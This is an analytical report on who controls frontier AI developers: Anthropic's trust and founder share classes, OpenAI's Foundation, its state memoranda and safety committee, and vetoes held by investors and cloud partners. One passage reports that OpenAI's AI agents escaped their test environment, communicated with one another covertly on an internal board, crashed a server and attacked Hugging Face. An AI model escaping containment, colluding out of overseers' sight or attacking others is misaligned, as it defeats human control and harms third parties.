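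The merger test weights votes by board seats, so much depends on this one seat. If all four Class T seats count as the trust's, the trust scores 100% × 4/7, or 57.1%. Founder LLC scores 50.1% × 3/7, or 21.5%, and the Class A votes together score 49.9% × 3/7, or 21.4%.

The founders also own Class A shares. According to Financial Express, these give each of them about 1.6% of the general votes, or about 11.2% for all seven. That adds 4.8 percentage points to the founders' side and leaves 16.6 for everyone else.

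| Holder | If the trust has four seats | If the seventh seat is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Seat that needs both sides | – | 14.3% |
| Founder LLC | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Other Class A shares | 16.6% | 16.6% |

If the trust is counted as holding four of the seven board seats, it passes the merger test's 50% line and is Anthropic's ultimate parent; if it is counted as holding three, nobody passes and Anthropic is its own ultimate parent. A lawyer could argue for either count, because the seventh seat belongs to Class T but the trust cannot fill it alone. A law that borrowed the merger test might therefore apply to the five trustees, or to nobody above the company. The foreign-investment test, which is based on power over important matters, could apply to both the trust and Founder LLC.

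The founders' scores of 21.5% and 4.8% add up to about 26%, which understates their strength because Class F's 50.1% of the general votes is enough to win all three remaining seats. If the founders do control the committee, the trust picks three directors, the founders pick three, and either side can block a candidate for the seventh seat.

### How the seven founders vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. The seven members decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, with one vote each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

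Any four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general votes, even if the other three and every public shareholder object. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has one of the founders' seven votes, so he cannot settle a shareholder vote alone, as one person can at Meta and SpaceX. Libnanews reported that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority.

The founders can vote their own Class A shares as they like. If all seven agreed, they would cast about 61.3% of the general votes (50.1% plus 11.2%). They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, but they could keep the votes on shares they donate. Dario Amodei already votes about 4.6 million shares that charitable funds hold, under proxies the funds cannot revoke.

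If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided enough members take part. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes cast favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and the proposal would get 60% overall. Public shareholders would then have real influence, although the founders would still own about 22% of Class A. A deadlock is unlikely to happen often, because seven members who all vote yes or no cannot tie. It would require an abstention, a choice between more than two options, a higher threshold or an even number of members.

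Class F has no end date. Founder control lasts as long as three of the seven keep a minimum number of shares, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Libnanews gave the steps that follow if they do not:

1. The number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row.
2. A further period of 450 days begins.
3. The company takes back the Class F share and pays nothing for it.

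The whole process takes at least 540 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. But if exactly three eligible founders remain, the share keeps its full weight, and two of them could direct 50.1% of the general votes if a simple majority were still enough. A founder who gave away most of their shares might also fall below the required shareholding and stop being eligible.

When Class F ends, the Class A shareholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the trust will keep its rights if the Class T share is still in place. KSL also reported that the board will then become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. An analyst should check whether Anthropic's charter preserves the trust's right to remove its directors without cause, because otherwise the trust might have to wait years to replace them.

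### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded on thezvi that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits what others have reported about the share classes. Under the 2023 design, a supermajority of shareholders could already change the trust without the trust's consent. Employees now hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz wrote that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and that Class E expires when Class F does. One plausible purpose of Class E is to give employees a say in whether to change or end the trust.

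That is an inference from the design, and the exact thresholds are unconfirmed. Libnanews noted only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. The 85% figure comes from a charter that predates Class F, and the company may have changed it since.

If the old 85% threshold still applied and all general votes counted, the founders' 61.3% would fall 23.7 points short, so they would need about three-fifths of the remaining 38.7%. If only Class A votes counted, the founders would have about 22% and need most of the other shareholders' votes. Nobody could reach 85% without the founders under either count. Class E could change these sums, depending on how many votes it carries. The charter in force since the listing should show which classes vote on the trust and what majority they need. Until someone reports those terms, Mowshowitz's reading is plausible but unverified.

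The founders can also defeat the trust on a particular decision more simply, without any action by shareholders or employees. If the seventh director sides with the three directors the founders elected, those four outvote the trust's three.

### The trustees, the directors and what the trust has done

Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, has chaired the trust since 2023. The other original trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Matheny and Christiano had left by April 2024. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

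Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano's departure and Bernanke's arrival fit that view, although two changes are weak evidence. Anthropic had promised trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

The trust's best-documented decision is its choice of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director in May 2025. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society as reasons for the choice, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings is now the lead independent director.

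Daniela Amodei chairs the board, whose other members include Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and Microsoft finance chief, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may have one. Hastings has a small holding of Anthropic shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more at the listing. Anthropic said in 2023 that paying directors in shares helps align their incentives with shareholders' financial interests. The trust can choose directors who care about its purpose, but those directors may still gain when the share price rises.

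### From the trustees to a release

The trust has never had the power to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. A company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, even after it had elected three of the five directors. The trust also has no direct power to stop a training run or hold back a model. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal with long-range issues, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate models for catastrophic risks rather than rush to be first to market. It did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

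Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was structuring the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a crisis at Anthropic like the one at OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive. Dismissing Anthropic's chief executive would now take the votes of four of the seven directors, if all of them voted.

If the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider unsafe, they can ask the company for the test results and urge the three directors they elected to object. Those directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they don't have to agree, and the trustees' only real sanction is to replace them. Even if all three object, they need a fourth vote. If the founders' directors vote against them, the seventh director decides, and the trust cannot replace that person without the nominating committee's consent. Stavros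 Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that the trust would have to go to the trouble of removing directors and might not be able to remove a majority.

If the seventh seat is empty or its holder abstains, the board may split three to three, and a tied motion fails. A tie on a motion to stop the release would therefore let the executives go ahead, but if Anthropic's rules required the board to approve the release first, a tie would block it. An analyst assessing the trust's power over a release needs to find out whether the executives can release a model without the board's approval.

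## Reading a controlling nonprofit's powers: OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the whole board of the company beneath it, and one of the nonprofit's committees can stop a release directly. Anthropic's trust can influence a release only through the directors it elects. The nonprofit's formal powers are therefore stronger, but most of the people who hold them are also directors of the company it controls. An analyst has to check who sits on each board as well as what the documents allow.

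### The structure since October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring. The nonprofit at the top, OpenAI, Inc., took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then owned 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

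The Foundation controls the Group through a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors. It therefore scores 100% under the merger test. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control". The 74% is the share of the company's value that others own.

The chain of control ends at the Foundation, which has no shareholders. In a nonprofit without voting members, the sitting directors ordinarily choose new ones. Unless its bylaws let someone else name half of its board, the Foundation is OpenAI's ultimate parent.

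OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the cap at 100 times the value of an investor's original holding, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit's control and leave it with shares. It dropped that plan in May 2025 under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but the new structure still abolished the profit caps.

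### The terms of the California memorandum

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI wanted their agreement before it restructured. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract with the nonprofit. The attorney general agreed not to object, and the nonprofit accepted terms that cover its own conduct and that of the public benefit corporation, which is not a party. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC signed on behalf of the nonprofit.

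**Consent.** Paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's written approval before the PBC can:

1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. change the mission stated in its charter;
3. sell the company or its material assets;
4. issue more Class N shares;
5. create or issue other shares that vote for directors, with some exceptions for Class B shares;
6. change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N.

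None of these steps is a covered decision. The Class N rights don't require the Group to get the Foundation's consent before it starts a large training run or releases a model. The six consents protect the Foundation's power to choose the people who make such decisions. They last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give those shares up.

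Under paragraph 8, the Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC balance shareholders' interests against other interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

Suppose OpenAI's testers ask for six more weeks with a new model, and the delay would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors can consider the shareholders' loss only if they treat the request as an ordinary scheduling question rather than a safety issue. The memorandum leaves "safety and security issues" largely undefined, although the term includes every decision that members of the nonprofit's safety committee make in that role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI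 has not published its own interpretation.

Directors might also argue that the mission itself needs the $2 billion. Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the new structure makes the mission and commercial success advance together. The duty would still rule out delaying a safety fix just to please investors, but it allows directors to argue that the money will fund safety work later.

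Fortune reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. The memorandum relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the change to the tax filings does not alter the directors' duty.

**Notice.** Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

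- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

An incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto, and it does not apply to training runs or releases.

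The memorandum also requires senior staff of the PBC to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees to be available twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually. The first report was due around late October 2026, and none had appeared by early September.

Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no fines, and neither side can end it alone. The attorney general reserved all other rights, including the general power to supervise charities.

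This partly fills a gap in PBC law, which lets nobody sue on the public's behalf. If the Foundation's directors let the company neglect the mission, an attorney general could sue over their duties to the nonprofit or over a breach of the memorandum. Because the PBC is not a party to the memorandum, a suit over one of its promises would probably have to go through the Foundation. Court cases are also slow, so OpenAI could release a model long before a judge ruled on whether the Foundation should have stopped the release.

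### Delaware's terms

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on the day the restructuring closed. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) matches the California terms on the appointment of directors, the duty to put the mission first and the safety committee.

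The two sets of terms differ in small ways. Only California's require notice before a headquarters leaves the state. They also describe the separation of the two boards differently, and that difference mattered in September 2026. Because the Foundation and the Group are both Delaware entities, Delaware law governs their directors' duties whichever attorney general brings a case.

### Who else can remove a director

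Both attorneys general gave the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the Group's directors, but only "the power" to remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which cites the Group's charter, they can do so with two-thirds of the shareholder vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's report incorrectly described the Foundation's appointment and removal powers as both exclusive.

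The other shareholders would find it hard to use this power against the Foundation's wishes. If every share has one vote, they hold 74% of the votes and need 66.7%, so about nine-tenths of their votes would have to be in favor. They could not succeed without Microsoft, because the rest of them together hold only 47%. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

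The shareholders can therefore remove a director but cannot appoint one. The power to remove could still influence the board, because a director who delayed a profitable model might lose the seat, and the other directors would notice.

An analyst should also check the charter for Class B's voting rights. The Group does not need the Foundation's consent under the fifth item of paragraph 7 to authorise more Class B shares and issue them to pay for an acquisition. That exception would be unnecessary if Class B had no vote on directors. New Class B shares could also dilute the Foundation's 26%, which would make the two-thirds vote easier to reach.

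### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over a release. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). It is now a committee of the Foundation's board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the memorandum bars the chair from the Group's board.

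The committee oversees how the whole OpenAI group develops and deploys models. It can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The Class N shares do not give the Foundation this power, so a reader who checked only the charter would miss it.

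The committee's power over the other covered decisions is less clear. The phrase "up to and including" could mean that halting a release is the strongest measure available, in which case the committee could not stop a training run or internal use of a model. It could also mean that the committee may order anything that reduces risk. A board resolution of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority, and the contract with the PBC should settle this, but OpenAI has published neither. The California attorney general should have a copy of the contract, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to supply it.

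Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees as an observer. He receives whatever the directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are sent about safety and security. The memorandum gives him no express right to reports that circulate only within a research team, so he depends on executives to tell the directors about a problem.

The committee may also lack the staff to use its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the PBC. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But under paragraph 13, the PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides how much that is if the two disagree.

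The Foundation's board can also change the committee's authority. It must give the California attorney general advance notice of a material change, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and does not require the attorney general's consent.

### The committee's part in the events of 2026

The committee has used its power to delay releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's approval is more than a formality, though the models, dates and reasons remain unknown.

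A harder test came that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during training and testing, but they had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May. Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

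These decisions concerned testing and internal use, where the committee's power is least clear. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings or had any say in resuming the evaluations. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

In August, OpenAI said a two-week pause and a slowdown in some of its most advanced training runs were meant to speed up work on safeguards. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. It has not published a committee vote or order on any of these steps, so the committee may have demanded the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

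The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model like Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee must have approved Astra's release or at least chosen not to stop it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when the report was published, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view of them.

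### Nine directors on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The eighth, Kolter, did not. Two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, to its board, but he is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

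| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the Group's board | Share of the Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

The last two rows assume that nobody left. Every director of the Group is also a director of the Foundation.

Both attorneys general required more separation between the two boards by 28 October 2026, one year after the restructuring. Delaware's summary calls for at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the Group's board. Christiano and Kolter meet that requirement. California's paragraph 14 requires "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

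"Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano, or anyone in office when the deadline arrives. OpenAI seemed to have the first meaning in mind at the time, because it wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. But even the critics did not insist on that reading, since Not For Private Gain had recommended appointing a new person to meet the requirement. It would also be odd to prefer an existing director who changed roles to a new one who had never been a director of the Group.

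The requirement is for two separate directors, whatever the size of the board. If OpenAI added the same ten people to both boards, two separate directors would still be enough.

OpenAI argues that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance" and makes the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit, because a separate nonprofit board would learn about the business second-hand and might find out about a release too late. Directors who serve on both boards hear the company's plans directly and can raise the mission while the company is making a decision, instead of objecting afterwards. Two boards with different members could also fight, and OpenAI had already been through one crisis, when its board dismissed Altman in 2023.

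Critics reply that the Foundation's directors are largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation's main power is to replace the Group's directors, and nine of its own eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. If the other two, Kolter and Christiano, wanted to remove a Group director, they would need four more votes for a majority, all from people who serve with that director at the Group. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors are mainly loyal to the PBC, their power to hire and fire its board means almost nothing. That power would then mainly protect them from large shareholders.

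Kolter's testimony weakens Weissman's claim, since the two formal delays are examples of the nonprofit restraining the business. But the delays came from the one committee whose chair has no seat on the Group's board, so they are weak evidence that the other directors would act against the company they help run. Every committee member except Kolter and Christiano must also be a director of the Group, so those two may be outnumbered even on the committee.

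The safeguards against divided loyalty are weak. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, but the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain noted that Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI's website presents as customers.

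The Foundation also has a financial reason to want growth. Besides its 26% stake, it has a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. The money would go to charity, not the directors, so the incentive is weaker than a personal stake. But a director who believes in the Foundation's health research could sincerely see a delayed product as a loss to the public.

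Christiano's appointment is the best sign that outside pressure has had some effect. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He described his decision to join as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and urged people to judge developers by results that outsiders can check. He joined after Astra's release had begun, so he had no part as a director in the decision to release it.

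### The planned stock-market listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In August, its finance chief told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). OpenAI had still not set a date by early December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

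A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because new shares without a vote for directors would leave Class N's rights unchanged. The company would normally need the Foundation's written approval to give new shareholders a vote for directors. If it also reduced the Class N rights, the attorneys general would get their 21 days' notice. As of early September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no such step and no amendment to the Group's charter since the restructuring. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive the listing.

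The listing would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake. If the new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, the stake would fall to 23.4%. The other shareholders would then need about 87% of their combined votes to remove a director over the Foundation's objection, down from about 90%.

OpenAI would probably qualify as a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules, because one holder chooses its board. Anthropic used that status to put a founder on its nominating committee. OpenAI has less freedom to do so, because paragraph 16 of the California memorandum requires its audit, pay and nominating committees to have only independent directors.

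OpenAI is already under growing pressure to earn money. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December that revenue would be the company's most important business metric. He also told them to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". The directors' duty to put the mission first will matter most when revenue and the mission conflict, and outsiders will be able to follow such a conflict only if OpenAI reports what its safety committee decides.

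### OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust compared

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All nine | Three of seven alone, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Who chooses its members | Ordinarily its sitting directors | Its sitting trustees, after consulting the company |
| Members who are also company directors | Nine of eleven | None known |
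| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None directly |
| Information | The committee's chair receives what the company's directors receive | Trustees can request information and get notice of some major actions |
| Financial stake | 26% and a warrant | Negligible |
| Who can give up or weaken its powers | Its own board, with notice to the attorneys general for the main changes | A large supermajority of shareholders, among others; the current threshold is unconfirmed |
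| Who can sue if it neglects its purpose | The attorneys general | The company and some long-standing shareholders |

Suppose that a week before a release, testers at OpenAI and Anthropic warn that their company's new model is unsafe. OpenAI's safety committee could stop the release if it learned of the warning and a majority of its members agreed to halt it. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, and those directors would still need one more vote for a majority.

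The trust is better placed to act if the board itself is the problem, for example because it has approved one risky release after another. The trustees could replace three directors without losing anything themselves. At OpenAI, at least four of the people who had approved the releases would have to vote to change the board they sit on.

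## Finding vetoes held by investors, partners and governments

Some investors, cloud companies and governments can stop a training run even though they hold few or no votes. They get this power from clauses in contracts and charters, so an analyst has to read those clauses and check whether each one applies to a covered decision.

The documents can be hard to find. A company that lists its shares in the US must file its material contracts with its prospectus, though it may black out sensitive terms. A private company may put an investor's rights in an unpublished side letter, as Anthropic did for Google in October 2022. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), learned of these rights only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon's deal with Anthropic, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

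### Clauses to look for

| Clause | What the holder can do | Covered decisions it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Protective provision | Refuse consent to a listed step | A large training run, if the list includes heavy spending or borrowing; a release only if the list says so |
| Board observer seat | Attend board meetings and read the papers, without a vote | None directly, but the observer may hear of a run or release in time to object |
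| Exclusivity | Be the only supplier of computing power, or the only cloud that sells the model | A training run, if the supplier is short of chips; the timing and place of a release |
| Rights over models and code | Use, adapt or sell the developer's models | The holder's own use or release of a model, even after the developer halts its own |
| Limits on selling to others | Refuse or restrict deals with rivals | A release through a particular partner or product |
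| Loan or computing contract that the holder can cut off | Demand repayment or suspend service after a listed event | Starting or continuing a training run; keeping a released model online |

A contract clause can delay a model's release even if it doesn't mention releases. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, describes a partnership that effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly. The developer therefore could not release a new model itself before launching it on that cloud. If the cloud company needed three weeks to get the model running, the developer would have to wait that long to release it.

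### A test for separating influence from control

For each holder, the analyst can ask whether it could force or block a covered decision alone and within weeks. The time limit matters because a developer can go from final tests to release in a few weeks, so a power that takes longer to use would come too late. A holder that needs allies can do only what they agree to.

Suppose a cloud company rents chips to Tarn Models and may suspend service on ten days' notice if it considers a training run dangerous. It can block the run, so it controls that decision, although it can't make Tarn start another. If the contract allows suspension only for unpaid bills, the cloud company has no such control while Tarn pays.

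The cloud company could still break the contract, cut Tarn off and pay damages later. Its decision would depend partly on how much it would lose. FTC staff quoted an internal document in which one cloud company expected to recover its capital costs if its AI partner ran out of money, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. The document didn't concern a dispute, but it suggests that a supplier can sometimes afford to lose even a very large customer.

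Holders who fail the test are still worth recording, because several weak forms of influence can add up, and a change of contract can turn influence into control.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2025 but had few formal powers over it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft's vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. Microsoft could not appoint directors. It gained a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board in December 2023, after the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal, and gave up the seat in July 2024.

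Investors can use even ordinary protective rights as bargaining tools. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence on another matter. The CMA redacted both the right and the other matter from its published decision, but said that the right was a kind of investor protection and that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. A protective provision that lists no covered decision can therefore still affect one if the company needs the holder's consent to something else at the time.

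Microsoft also had influence through its contracts. For several years it was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, and OpenAI had to host its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In early 2023, OpenAI told Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI was able to make a deal with Apple, apparently because Microsoft was content with it. Throughout, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

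OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence it, but later gave examples of Microsoft using its means of influence. A developer's denial that a partner has power over it is weak evidence, especially when a regulator might act on the answer.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. Both were to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Previously, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, which Fortune (2025) described as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Under the new terms, announced by Microsoft (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify OpenAI's declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products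 would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

The panel would have had no direct power over a covered decision. If OpenAI claimed AGI and the panel disagreed, OpenAI could still have released the model, but it would have had to keep selling its API through Azure.

Another October term came closer to a veto on release. It let OpenAI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. OpenAI would hardly have needed that permission unless the contract otherwise restricted such releases.

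In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Meanwhile, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy large amounts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers.

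On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the February and April statements, inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft read it the same way. Their reading is persuasive because neither the payments nor the licence now seems to depend on AGI, which would leave the panel with nothing to decide.

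Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and keeps its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. None of the published terms lets Microsoft order a training run or block an ordinary release, and OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors through its Class N shares. On this evidence, Microsoft has influence over OpenAI but not control, and less influence than it had in 2023. It might still be able to stop a particular training run, depending on the terms on which Azure can suspend service.

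The licence raises a separate problem because it lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". If OpenAI's safety committee halted a release, Microsoft might already have a copy of the model, and the licence would determine whether the halt applied to Microsoft. An analyst should therefore list every company that holds a usable copy and find out who can order each one to stop using it.

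### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic through non-voting shares and loans that could convert into them, and both held Class N shares at the listing. By early 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, according to figures the FTC compiled from press reports. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's, which was more than Google had reportedly invested.

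Both investors may consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. Amazon also has the right to hear first about a possible change of control, so that it can make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. These rights could slow a sale of Anthropic, but they do not let either investor block a release.

Cutting off computing power would give a supplier stronger leverage. Anthropic uses more than one supplier, which limits what each can do alone, but it cannot quickly move a half-finished training run. Amazon and Google design different chips, and the FTC found that technical barriers can make it costly for a developer to change clouds. Either supplier might therefore be able to interrupt a run for weeks, if its contract allows, even if neither could stop Anthropic from training models altogether.

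Large commitments can also put pressure on directors to release a model, even if no supplier says anything. If the $417 billion in future leases disclosed in Anthropic's filing fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $3.5 billion a month. It would still owe that amount during a six-month halt, which could reduce the revenue it uses to pay.

### What the FTC and the CMA concluded

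FTC staff required Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents. The staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies varying consultation, control and exclusivity rights, as well as confidential technical and financial information. In at least one partnership, employees could work inside the other company's teams. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for rivals to obtain chips and engineers.

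The report did not apply a legal test of control or allege that anyone broke the law. It also left out many details to protect business secrets, so outsiders cannot tell which developer had to launch its models on its partner's cloud.

The CMA did apply a test. UK merger law recognises three levels of control:

- **material influence**, the ability to affect a company's policy significantly;
- **de facto control**, the ability to determine that policy in practice;
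- **a controlling interest**, meaning outright legal control.

"Policy" here means the company's strategy and its behaviour in the market. The CMA can review a deal only if the investor reaches a new level of control and the deal meets a size test. In 2024, a deal met that test if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

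| Partnership | Level of control found | Why the CMA could not review it |
|---|---|---|
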